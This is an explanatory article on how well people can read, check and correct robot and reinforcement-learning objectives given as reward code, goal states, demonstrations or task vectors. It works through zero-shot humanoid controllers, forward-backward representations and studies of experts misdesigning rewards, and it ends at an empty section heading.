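# How well people can audit an agent's objective given as reward code, a goal state, demonstrations or a task vector

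## What are the ways to give an agent an objective, and what does auditing one involve?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a balancing robot, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its objective is the result that its actions should bring about. Much of the theory of objectives comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes where robots' rewards have come from. People have written them by hand for each task, computed them from the geometry of the scene, inferred them from demonstrations or learned them from human preferences. More recently, large language models have written them as code.

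The overseer is the person who has to decide whether the objective the agent ends up with is the intended one. Auditing an objective means reading it, checking it against what people intended, and correcting it where it is wrong. How hard this is depends a good deal on the form of the objective, which here can be a reward function written as code, a goal state, a set of demonstrations, or a list of numbers known as a task vector.

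### One request in four forms

Suppose someone wants a humanoid robot to walk forward with its left hand up. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated humanoid, trained at Meta, that can take a request like this in any of the four forms.

The *state* is a description of the situation at one instant. For this humanoid it consists of 358 numbers for the pose, rotations and velocities of the body. An *action* is what the agent does next, in this case 69 numbers that set targets for the joints, thirty times a second. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent gets from states to actions. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, and the agent should act so that the numbers add up to as much as possible. Tirinzoni and colleagues print a reward for "walking with left hand up", which in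 Python would look roughly like this:

```python
def reward(state):
    v = state.vx**2 + state.vy**2
    walking = 1 < v < 1.5
    hand_up = state.left_wrist_height > 1.2
    return 1 if (walking and hand_up) else 0
```

Here vx and vy are the horizontal velocities of the pelvis. The agent earns 1 at every step where both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Reward code in practice tends to be longer and spread across files. For example, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, from the robot simulation toolkit ManiSkill, imports a separate module called `rewards`, so an overseer with only that file may not have the whole rule.

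The agent maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. Tirinzoni and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.98 per step, so at thirty steps a second, a reward a little over one second away counts half as much as an immediate one. This preference for the near future is part of the objective, but it does not appear in the code above.

A *goal state* is a situation the agent should bring about, given as an image, a pose or a list of facts. For this request, the overseer would see a still figure in mid-stride with its left hand in the air.

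A *demonstration* is a recorded example of behaviour. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes learning from demonstration as acquiring skills by observing or emulating an expert. The overseer could play a few seconds of motion capture in which a person walks with one hand up. Tirinzoni and colleagues used about 29 hours of motion capture for training. Their recordings contain only the body's position and orientation, with velocities estimated afterwards. The recordings do not include the commands that would make a robot move that way.

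A *task vector* exists only in a particular kind of agent, called a *zero-shot agent*. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trains for one reward function and has to train again for another. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines a zero-shot agent as one that first learns about its environment without any reward. Once given a reward, it must produce a good policy at once, using only elementary computation and no further learning or planning. The user may specify the reward as an explicit function or as a fairly small set of example states, each with a score.

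Such an agent has a family of policies, and the task vector, written z, selects which one it runs. In the Meta humanoid, z is a list of 256 numbers, which the overseer would see without labels, starting with something like 0.31, −1.12, 0.07. The agent can compute z from a reward function, a pose or a recording with little more than averaging, so each of these readable forms becomes such a list before the robot moves.

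### Reading, checking and correcting

Reading an objective means predicting an agent's behaviour from the objective as it stands, before any run. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines this as a test in which the reader gets an objective and a trace, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and has to tell whether an agent that pursued the objective optimally could have produced that trace. A reader can do this quite well for the code above. A robot standing still with its hand up would earn nothing, but it would earn the full reward for walking backwards or sideways with its hand up, or for moving with both hands up.

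Rani and colleagues call an objective *underspecified* for a target behaviour if an optimal agent might do something else instead. They call it *overspecified* if it ensures the target behaviour but a shorter specification would too. Too much detail can rule out good solutions that the designer had not thought of, while too little invites unexpected behaviour. Taken literally, the definition makes nearly every real objective underspecified, since nobody who asks a robot to walk cares about the exact angle of its right elbow. An auditor can more usefully ask whether any of the behaviours left open would be unwelcome.

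Checking an objective means finding mismatches between it and what people intended. Here the request was to walk *forward*, but the code doesn't specify a direction. (Tirinzoni and colleagues were describing only "walking", so this was no mistake for their purpose.) Watching the robot might never reveal the gap. Tirinzoni and colleagues also wrote a reward for running that specifies only speed, and their agent ran forward anyway. They attribute this to the training recordings, most of which show people running forward. An overseer who judged that objective by the agent's behaviour would approve it, but a different agent with the same reward could behave unexpectedly.

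To correct an objective, the overseer must be able to foresee the effect of a change. The obvious repair to the code is to add the condition `vx > 0`, but whether this works depends on how vx is defined outside the function. If vx is velocity relative to the way the robot faces, the condition means "forward". If it is velocity along a fixed axis of the room, the robot earns reward for heading towards one particular wall, possibly backwards. An overseer can foresee the result only if they know which convention applies. One might correct a pose by moving a limb, or a demonstration by recording another take. One could also raise the fortieth entry of a task vector from 0.2 to 0.9, but couldn't tell from the list of numbers what that would do.

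A person may pass one of these tests and fail another. They may see in a demonstration that the arm is too low but have no way to edit the recording. They may also predict exactly what a reward function will produce but be unable to check whether that result is right, because nobody has said clearly what they want.

### Intention, stated objective and behaviour

Auditing an objective means checking it against what the designer intended, which is rarely written down. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, model an intention as a set of expectations about how often the agent should visit various states, such as never entering a dangerous state and often entering a desirable one. They give two reasons why designers don't simply list these expectations. The list may be far longer than a reward function, and a designer may not think to forbid something that seems impossible,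 such as a robot jumping onto the table.

In their account, the designer picks a reward that would satisfy the expectations in the world as the designer understands it. The reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's actual environment violates at least one expectation. A reward function can therefore be misspecified because the designer was wrong about the environment, even if it is exactly what the designer meant to write.

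In an example from Mechergui and Sreedharan, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward that the supervisor thinks will lead to the safe state therefore sends the agent to the unsafe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that sometimes no reward function both looks right to the supervisor and produces the result the supervisor wants. However carefully the supervisor reads the rewards during an audit, they will approve the faulty one and reject the one that works, because they are mistaken about the switches. They can discover this mistake only from information about the environment.

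Their definition deals with optimal policies, and trained agents are seldom optimal. So there can be a gap between what the designer wants and the stated objective, and another between the stated objective and what the trained agent does. Tirinzoni and colleagues measured the second gap. On 45 reward functions, their zero-shot agent reached 61% of the return of agents trained from scratch on each reward with TD3, a standard algorithm. An overseer who worked out the best possible behaviour under one of those rewards would often have predicted behaviour that the zero-shot agent did not achieve.

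Parts of the reward code can also fail to reach the agent. The locomotion rewards in the same test suite penalize strong control actions, a common way to prevent jerky movement. But the zero-shot agent infers its task from states alone, and Tirinzoni and colleagues write that they rely entirely on pre-training to keep it from moving too fast. An overseer who read the code would reasonably expect the penalty to make the agent move gently. The agent may well do so, but not because of the penalty, and increasing the penalty would be a poor way to make its movement gentler.

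A higher return also doesn't show that an agent does what its designer intended. Tirinzoni and colleagues showed 50 human raters pairs of videos, one from the zero-shot agent and one from a TD3 agent, without revealing which was which. On the reward tasks, the raters judged the two about equally successful at the described task. They found the zero-shot agent more human-like in 83% of cases and the TD3 agent in 4%, although TD3 had collected more reward. The rewards contained no term for natural movement, and the TD3 agents learned from the reward alone, while the zero-shot agent had also acquired a bias towards human motion from its training recordings. A designer who assumed without saying so that "walk" meant "walk like a person" would therefore have got that behaviour because of the recordings, since the reward code didn't specify it.

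### Why a readable form is easy to misread

People use their own knowledge of walking, running and raising a hand to fill gaps in an objective, which makes the gaps hard to notice. In the walking code, the limits 1 and 1.5 apply to the *square* of the speed, so the robot has to move at between 1 and about 1.22 metres per second. Many readers will take the limits as speeds and assume a much wider range. The running reward requires the squared speed to exceed 2, and a brisk walk of about 1.42 metres per second is enough for that. Someone who saw the word "run" beside that line could easily approve it.

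A goal picture is easier to misread. A figure in mid-stride looks like walking, but the target poses in the Meta experiments have every velocity set to zero, so an agent with this goal should reach the pose and freeze. Goals that cover only part of the body specify too little. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a target for one hand leaves the robot's stance and its other arm largely free. A demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter, even though it seems to leave nothing out. The person in the recording walks at a certain pace, in a certain direction, perhaps with a slight limp, and any of these may not be part of the request.

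People can find one form of objective clearer than another without understanding it better. In the user study by Rani and colleagues, most participants found it easier to predict behaviour from goals than from reward functions, but they were about equally accurate with both. The study used small, deterministic tasks, so accuracy might differ between the two on a humanoid. The task vector has one modest advantage, which is that its 256 unlabelled numbers are unlikely to give anyone a false sense of understanding.

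### Why the question is practical

When each objective needed its own training run, engineers could notice a mistake during the run. A zero-shot agent can take on a new objective without one. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that scoring stored states under a new reward takes about seven seconds and computing the task vector takes three more, after which the humanoid can start to move. Each new objective is another chance for error, and engineers may have very little time to catch it before the agent acts.

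Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, ran such an agent on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which follows rewards, poses and recorded motions without retraining. They argue that reward functions make the robot intuitive to use, but they also found that a single arm-raising reward could produce several different behaviours. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to objects, so a reward supplied after training can make the robot carry, push or kick them. Misreading a reward for kicking could do some damage, which is more serious than the odd posture that results from misreading one for raising an arm.

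Other systems add a step between the person and the robot. *OMG* (2026) turns language, audio or human motion into reference movements for a humanoid to follow, so a spoken request becomes something like a demonstration, even though the speaker never recorded one. Designers have not settled on which form of input such robots should accept. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) offers an interface with several control modes but says it remains unclear whether this is the right abstraction.

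## How does a reward, goal or demonstration become a task vector?

A zero-shot agent learns in advance which states each of its many policies would lead to. When it is given an objective, it only has to calculate which policy leads to the states that the objective rewards. The result is the task vector z.

### Where a policy leads and what it earns

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows a fixed policy. The *successor measure*, M(s, a, s′), is the expected number of visits to each state s′ from then on, with later visits discounted. At the discount factor of 0.98 that Tirinzoni and colleagues used, the counts for all states together come to 50. The expected return from taking action a, known as the *action value* Q, is then a sum over all states s′:

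Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × r(s′)

M depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so an agent that knew M for every policy could compare the policies under a new reward without further experience. However, a humanoid's state consists of hundreds of continuous numbers, so no table could hold M. Successor features and forward-backward representations are two ways to compress M.

### Successor features

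*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) traces the first approach to Peter Dayan's 1993 work on small, countable environments. In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues extended it to continuous environments by adding up features instead of counting states. A *feature* is a number computed from the state, such as the speed of the pelvis or the height of the left wrist. A policy's *successor features*, written ψ(s, a), are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy.

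If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return is the same weighted sum of their totals. For example, if the reward is twice the speed plus the wrist height, the action value is twice the total future speed plus the total future wrist height. The weights, here (2, 1), can serve as the task vector.

This evaluates a policy but does not find a good one, so a later version learns a family of policies, one for each z. The policy for z takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent trains on random values of z. For a new reward, ordinary linear regression over a sample of states finds the feature weights that best reproduce the reward, and these weights become z.

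The choice of features determines which rewards a task vector can express. Touati and colleagues give an example of a bad choice, a maze in which the two features are the agent's x and y coordinates. These describe its position completely, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going further in some direction. No choice of weights rewards the agent for reaching one particular spot, so the agent can't learn to navigate to it.

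### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing features by learning them together with the policies. Their agent trains two neural networks, F and B, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. Together the two lists approximate the successor measure:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here M is defined for the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. Touati and Ollivier think of F as representing the future of a state and B as the ways to reach one. If F·B is large, the agent can get from the state given to F to the state given to B. The two approaches are closely related. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains that F predicts the discounted sum of B's outputs along the path of the policy for z, so F plays the same role as ψ.

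Touati and Ollivier train the networks on an observed step from one state to the next, a random z, and an unrelated state s′ from the data. The visits to s′ expected from the first state should equal any visit now plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. Training adjusts F and B to reduce the mismatch, without using any reward.

The policy for z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. Substituting the factored form of M into the sum for Q shows why. F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum, leaving the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data, written z_r. Under the reward r, the policy for any z therefore has action values F(s, a, z)·z_r.

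The policy for z_r chooses the action that maximises F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, which is also the policy's own action value. In every state it therefore already takes the best action, given how it will behave afterwards. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, a policy with this property is optimal. This gives Touati and Ollivier's theorem that, if the factorisation holds exactly for every z, the policy for z_r is optimal for any bounded reward r.

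### The three encodings

For a reward function, the task vector z is the average of r(s)B(s) over states from the training data. For a goal state, z is B(goal), because a goal amounts to a reward at a single state. For a demonstration, z is the average of B over the recorded states.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a building has four rooms that are equally common in the data. A real agent would have to learn B, but here we set B(kitchen) = (1, 1), B(hall) = (1, −1), B(study) = (−1, 1) and B(lab) = (−1, −1).

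| Objective | Calculation | z | z rescaled to length √2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that pays 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere | (1, 1) / 4 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| The kitchen as a goal state | B(kitchen) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A demonstration, half in the kitchen and half in the hall | [(1, 1) + (1, −1)] / 2 | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

The reward code and the goal state give vectors that point the same way but differ in length. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the difference in length doesn't change the task. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations usually keep z on a sphere of radius √d. The last column applies this rescaling, which makes the two vectors identical.

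Converting the demonstration to a vector loses more information. Code that gave a reward of 1 in both the kitchen and the hall would produce the vector (0.5, 0), which points the same way as the demonstration's (1, 0). An agent given the demonstration's vector therefore has no reason to divide its time between the two rooms as the demonstrator did. The vector also doesn't record which room came first, because an average ignores order.

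To follow a motion in order, the agent computes a new vector at every step from a short moving window of upcoming states. *CrossBFM* (2026) gives the formula as the sum of B over the window, rescaled to the allowed length. An overseer of a motion-tracking robot would thus have 500 vectors to check for a ten-second dance at fifty control steps a second.

*BFMTrack* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this method. The method treats the motion inside each window as a steady behaviour, but some motions, such as leaps, are not steady. It also switches z at every step, although the policy was not trained with z changing that often.

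Because the reward encoding is an average, adding two rewards adds their vectors. Touati and Ollivier used this to compose tasks after training. To make an agent reach one place and avoid others, they took B(goal) and subtracted a multiple of B for each forbidden place. They also added the vectors of two equally good targets, and the agent went to the nearer one. An overseer can follow this arithmetic without understanding any entry of z, although someone still has to choose how heavily to weight the forbidden places.

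### Rewards that the vector cannot hold

The optimality theorem requires an exact factorisation. Touati and Ollivier prove that one exists in a finite environment if the dimension d is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that a smaller d is not enough. In a continuous environment d would have to be infinite. Touati and colleagues state that with a finite d, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the *span* of the features, meaning weighted sums of the entries of B.

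In the four-room building, d is 2, and many rewards fall outside the span. For example, if reward code gives −1 in the kitchen and the lab and 0 elsewhere, the two rooms' contributions cancel and z is (0, 0), the same as for code that gives 0 everywhere. In general, according to Touati and Ollivier, the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

In practice the result can be worse than zero, because an agent estimates the average from a sample. If a sample of 100 states happened to contain 26 from the kitchen and 24 from the lab, z would be (−0.02, −0.02). Rescaling turns that into (−1, −1), the vector for the lab as a goal, so the agent would head straight for a room that the code penalises. An overseer could read and check this code without error and still not foresee the behaviour. Even the kitchen-only reward lies partly outside the span, which matters when translating its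 vector back into a reward.

Touati and Ollivier also prove a limit on how much return is lost to errors in the factorisation. If F·B differs from its target, M divided by ρ, by ε on average, the policy's return falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 150ε. No policy can fall short by more than 50 in that setting, so the bound is informative only if ε is below a third. Since the target averages 50, F·B's average error would have to be under 0.7% of that average. Zheng and colleagues prove that if d is too small for an exact factorisation, the predicted action values for some rewards are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

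How much this matters depends on which rewards people want. Touati and Ollivier describe an agent that can step left or right around a ring of positions. It needs only two numbers, a sine and a cosine, to reach any position optimally, however long the ring is. Goals can therefore need far fewer dimensions than arbitrary rewards.

When d is small, Touati and Ollivier expect F and B to learn broad, smooth rewards first and to blur local detail. In their maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. By the same reasoning, a reward for being in one half of a room should be encoded more accurately than a penalty for touching one small object in it, and such narrow penalties are often what an overseer cares about most.

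Forward-backward representations are not clearly more accurate than successor features. Touati and colleagues found in 2023 that forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of agents trained separately on each task, while successor features reached 74% with the best of ten choices of features. But when Di Ventura and colleagues later computed every source of error exactly in a grid world of 104 states, the total error was similar across methods. The methods differed mainly in where the error came from.

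### BFM-Zero: one vector space on a real robot

BFM-Zero (November 2025) is the agent that Li and colleagues ran on a real Unitree G1. A single policy controls the robot's 29 joints and takes every kind of objective as a z of 256 numbers. Li and colleagues trained the agent entirely in simulation, using about 2.4 hours of human motion capture. They also varied the simulated robot's friction, masses and other physical properties, and pushed it about, so that the policy would cope with a real robot. B receives 463 numbers describing the full simulated state, but the policy receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, plus a short history.

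The policy maximises a sum of three terms: F·z, a score for resembling human motion (weighted 0.05), and a set of penalties (weighted 0.02) for things like slipping feet, abrupt actions and joints near their limits. Li and colleagues found that removing the penalties barely changed the simulated results but made the real robot highly unstable. The motion score and the penalties apply whatever the user asks for, and neither appears in z, so an overseer who understood the task vector perfectly would still not know the robot's whole objective.

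Some requests cannot be represented in z. Li and colleagues express the robot's state relative to its own position and the direction it faces. According to *BeJEPA* (2026), this means BFM-Zero cannot learn goals that depend on the robot's position or heading in the world. Code that rewarded the robot for standing beside a certain door would therefore have no proper counterpart in z, even if z had unlimited dimensions. *BeJEPA* also learns to predict the robot's position and heading in the world, and it outperformed a version of BFM-Zero retrained with world positions as input.

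Li and colleagues tested the three kinds of objective in simulation. For motions and poses, they measured the combined error of all 29 joint angles, in radians. For 24 reward functions, they measured the return over 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 1 per step.

| Version and test | Tracking error | Return (at most 500) | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised version with full information, fixed physics | 1.07 | 299 | 1.03 |
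| Version for the real robot, varied physics | 1.10 | 222 | 1.14 |
| Same version in a second simulator | 1.08 | 207 | 1.10 |
| Second simulator, motions and poses from another dataset | 1.03 | not applicable | 1.47 |

If the error of 1.10 were spread evenly over the joints, each would be off by about 12 degrees, which is close enough for an observer to recognise most movements. Reward code may be the easiest of the three forms to read, but the robot followed it least reliably here. The version for the real robot lost 26% of the idealised version's return, compared with 2% for tracking and 11% for poses. Li and colleagues attribute the loss on rewards partly to rewards given only within narrow limits, so a slightly wrong movement gets none. They suspect that inferring z from data with varied physics also contributes.

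On the real G1, the average tracking error over six motions was 1.14, compared with 0.80 for the same motions in the varied simulation. Li and colleagues call the difference slight, though it is an increase of about 42%. Their evidence for rewards and poses on the real robot is qualitative. The robot sat, crouched and walked on command, and it walked backwards with its arms raised when they combined a reward for each. When a target pose was physically impossible, the robot settled into a natural pose close to it.

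They also varied the length of z. Average return on the reward tasks rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 273 with 256 and 307 with 512, which fits the theory that a longer z can represent more rewards. With 1,024 numbers, it fell to 252. This model could perform the tasks it had failed once a search found a better z, so it had failed them because it computed the wrong vector.

Li and colleagues describe the vector space as interpretable because similar motions lie close together. As a test, they averaged the vectors for each class of motion, such as dancing or falling and getting up, then assigned each ten-second clip to the class with the nearest average, which was correct 78.8% of the time. Many of the clips came from the same longer recordings, which makes the task easier. Knowing that a vector lies near "dance" would help an overseer notice a gross mistake, but not a hand at the wrong height.

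### Encoders that learn the translation

All these methods encode rewards linearly, so doubling a reward doubles its vector, and adding rewards adds their vectors. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, regard this as too restrictive and use a neural network instead. Their encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a sample of states with their rewards, in no particular order, and outputs z. A second network, the decoder, uses z to predict the rewards of states that the encoder did not receive. Training the two networks together, with a penalty on how much information z carries, forces z to summarise the whole reward function.

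Frans and colleagues generate the training rewards randomly, mixing rewards for reaching a single state, random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state, and random small neural networks. Once the encoder has converged, they freeze it and train a policy to maximise these rewards, giving the policy each reward's vector as input. They report that the resulting agents often outperformed earlier zero-shot methods on simulated robots.

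Such an encoder has no span limit, so in the four-room building it could in principle give the penalty on the kitchen and the lab a vector of its own instead of (0, 0). How well it encodes an objective depends instead on the training mixture. Frans and colleagues note that completely random rewards cannot be compressed, so someone has to decide which kinds of reward are likely. An objective unlike any of them may be encoded badly, and the overseer has no formula for predicting this. With a linear encoder, an extra line of reward code simply adds that line's vector to z, but with a transformer the overseer has to run the encoder again to see the effect. The decoder does, however, provide a built-in way to turn z back into rewards.

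Some humanoid controllers take goal states as input instead of a single task vector. The model in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, for example, learns by tracking motions. According to *Physical AI*, it encodes each future goal state, with its time offset, as a separate token that the policy network can attend to individually. This preserves the order of events, which averaging over a demonstration discards. But to make such a controller follow a reward function, a user first has to turn the reward into target states.

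### Newer ways to learn the vector space

Several papers from 2026 address the training of F and B, which is circular because F describes the policies and the policies come from F. Zheng and colleagues show that this circularity makes the usual proof of convergence fail, and it is still unknown whether training settles on a solution. In an environment with only three states, where they could compute the right answer, F and B still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

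Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns F and B for the fixed policy that produced the data, then uses z to select an improvement on that policy. In the same small environment, its errors fell below one in a million, measured against its own simpler target. It scored higher than the standard method on eight of ten larger benchmarks, although several of the differences were small. The biggest gain was for a four-legged robot, whose score rose from 246 to 645. Because z gives only one step of improvement, the policy may be suboptimal on tasks that need several.

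Other work looks for better successor features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains the features by predicting those of the next state. On its own, this training tends to produce features that barely distinguish one state from another. Adding a simple term that keeps the features distinct prevents this, and the results are competitive with those of more complex methods. TD-JEPA, another 2026 method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, learns the features and their long-run totals with a single training objective. In both methods z is still a set of weights on features, so the span limit remains.

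*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) widens the range of objectives an agent can take. An ordinary reward scores each state separately, while a general utility can score the whole pattern of an agent's visits, as in "spend half your time in the kitchen and half in the hall". The paper also gives a case in which the standard method may miss an optimal policy that chooses its actions at random.

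A more basic obstacle to reading task vectors is that, as Touati and Ollivier show, the solution for F and B is never unique. Rotating both changes every entry of z but leaves the agent's behavior exactly the same. The fortieth number in one robot's vector is therefore unrelated to the fortieth number in another's, even if the two robots are the same model and had the same training data. *CrossBFM* addresses this by training the B of a new robot body to produce vectors in an existing agent's coordinates. What an overseer has learned about regions of the existing agent's vector space could then apply to the new robot, at least to the extent that the two bodies can make the same movements.

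## Can people tell from reward code what an agent will do?

A line of reward code has a fixed meaning, unlike an entry in a task vector. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example in which a self-driving car scores 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. An overseer can see all three numbers and run the function on any situation they can describe, including a crash that has never happened. If a colleague changes the −50 to −5, an ordinary file comparison will show it. Several people can also review the same text without a robot or a training run.

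Real reward functions usually have more terms, which engineers tend to combine as a weighted sum. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) keep to this form partly because people can interpret it. The relative sizes of the weights are what matter.

However, running the function on a state gives only the reward for that state, while the agent maximises the return. How much return a behaviour earns depends on how long each situation lasts, how soon the agent can get back to it, and what happens on the way. The reward code usually doesn't contain these facts about the environment.

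### Four numbers and thirty experts

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well experts cope with this. The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. More than half were PhD students.

The task took place in a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some paths. The agent is hungry unless it ate in the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible.

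Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise would have matched the aim, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from it. But 97% of participants added incentives, such as credit for not being thirsty. Engineers call this *reward shaping* and use it to speed up learning.

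Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the optimal policy for the true aim. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed, but only 14 (47%) passed with them in opposite corners. The experts could train agents and watch the results, which is more help than someone auditing the code alone would get. They also knew that the layout would vary. Booth and colleagues shrank the grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle, but even on the smaller grid only 10 of 18 rewards passed in the hardest layout.

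The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest why so many failed. Most (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was in itself. Participant P25, for example, gave 1 to the best situation, −1 to the worst, and values in between to the other two. The optimal policy for P25's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards adding up over time.

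### Working through one reward

Participant P23 submitted a reward that we can write like this:

```python
def reward(hungry, thirsty):
    if hungry and thirsty:
        return -0.05
    if hungry or thirsty:
        return 0.5
    return 1.0
```

This reward looks sensible, since the agent earns most when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and loses a little when it is both. To predict what the agent will do, we need to compare two routines.

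In the first, the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking. It is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. In the second, it walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, then walks back to drink. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back at once because it can't eat while thirsty.

After a drink, the agent has an average of ten steps without thirst, and the walk to the food uses up some of them. On the smaller grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout, so the agent has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. That chance falls to 0.9⁹, or 39%, in the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps away. The table gives the average number of steps the agent spends in each condition between drinks, including the trips it abandons.

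| Condition | Reward per step | Steps, food 3 away | Steps, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Fed, thirsty | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Total steps | | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| Total reward | | 8.50 | 6.60 |
| **Average reward per step** | | **0.62** | **0.39** |

At a distance of three steps, commuting earns 0.62 per step and beats staying at the water. At nine steps it earns 0.39, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. The best policy changes between five and six steps. Under the true aim, commuting is better in both layouts, because the agent is fed 53% of the time at three steps and 23% at nine, but never if it stays at the water.

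This calculation ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that the agent starts at the water and that a drink always prevents thirst for at least one step. If thirst can return during the drink itself, staying earns about 0.45 and commuting earns 0.61 or 0.38, so the best policy still changes. Booth and colleagues, who used P23's discount factor, also found that the reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners but fails when they are in opposite corners.

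P23 understood this danger and warned during the session against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 added that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty makes this worse, yet the reward P23 submitted has both features. Knowing the general principle was evidently not enough to judge whether 0.5 was too much, which takes a calculation like the one above.

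### Paying for a means as if it were an end

In this world, drinking is only a means to eating. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly things can go when a reward function rewards a means for its own sake. Its example has three states. The agent spends a long time in a starting state with reward 0, passes through a middle state with reward −1 to reach a final state with a large reward, M, and then returns to the start. It can also choose to stay in the middle state.

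Suppose a designer gives the middle state a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. If the wait at the start lasts about 100 steps, going round the whole loop earns roughly 1% of M per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5%. The agent therefore stays there and gets −1 at every step by the designer's true standard, the worst possible result in this environment.

Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their three-state example, but they suggest two warning signs for other environments. One is a highly rewarded state that the agent can't visit often, and the other is a useful but unrewarding state where it can stay for a long time. Hungry-Thirsty has both when the food is far away. An overseer who found a bonus for an intermediate step in the code could look for these signs, but would also need to know the environment.

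Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that some shaping bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. These bonuses reward the agent for moving to a more promising state and take the reward back when it leaves. For Hungry-Thirsty, this would mean a reward for quenching thirst and a matching penalty for becoming thirsty again, so the agent would gain nothing by standing at the water. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends that designers write any shaping separately from the true reward. A reader could then tell which terms describe the aim and which only help the agent learn.

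### The same code with another algorithm

Unlike the optimal agent considered so far, a real agent learns by a particular algorithm, and may learn well from one reward but badly from another that looks much the same. P20 tried the reward values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. Agents trained with DDQN, a standard algorithm, were fed for an average of about 28 of the 200 steps per training episode under the first reward, and for 0.2 under the second.

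Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it suits one learning set-up at the expense of others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt clearly outperformed the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test was fairly lenient because one algorithm was enough and "clearly" meant four more fed steps per episode (20,000 over 5,000 episodes).

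Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and each time ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So an overseer who knew which of two rewards worked better at one discount factor would still know almost nothing about which worked better at the other.

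### Choosing between two rewards

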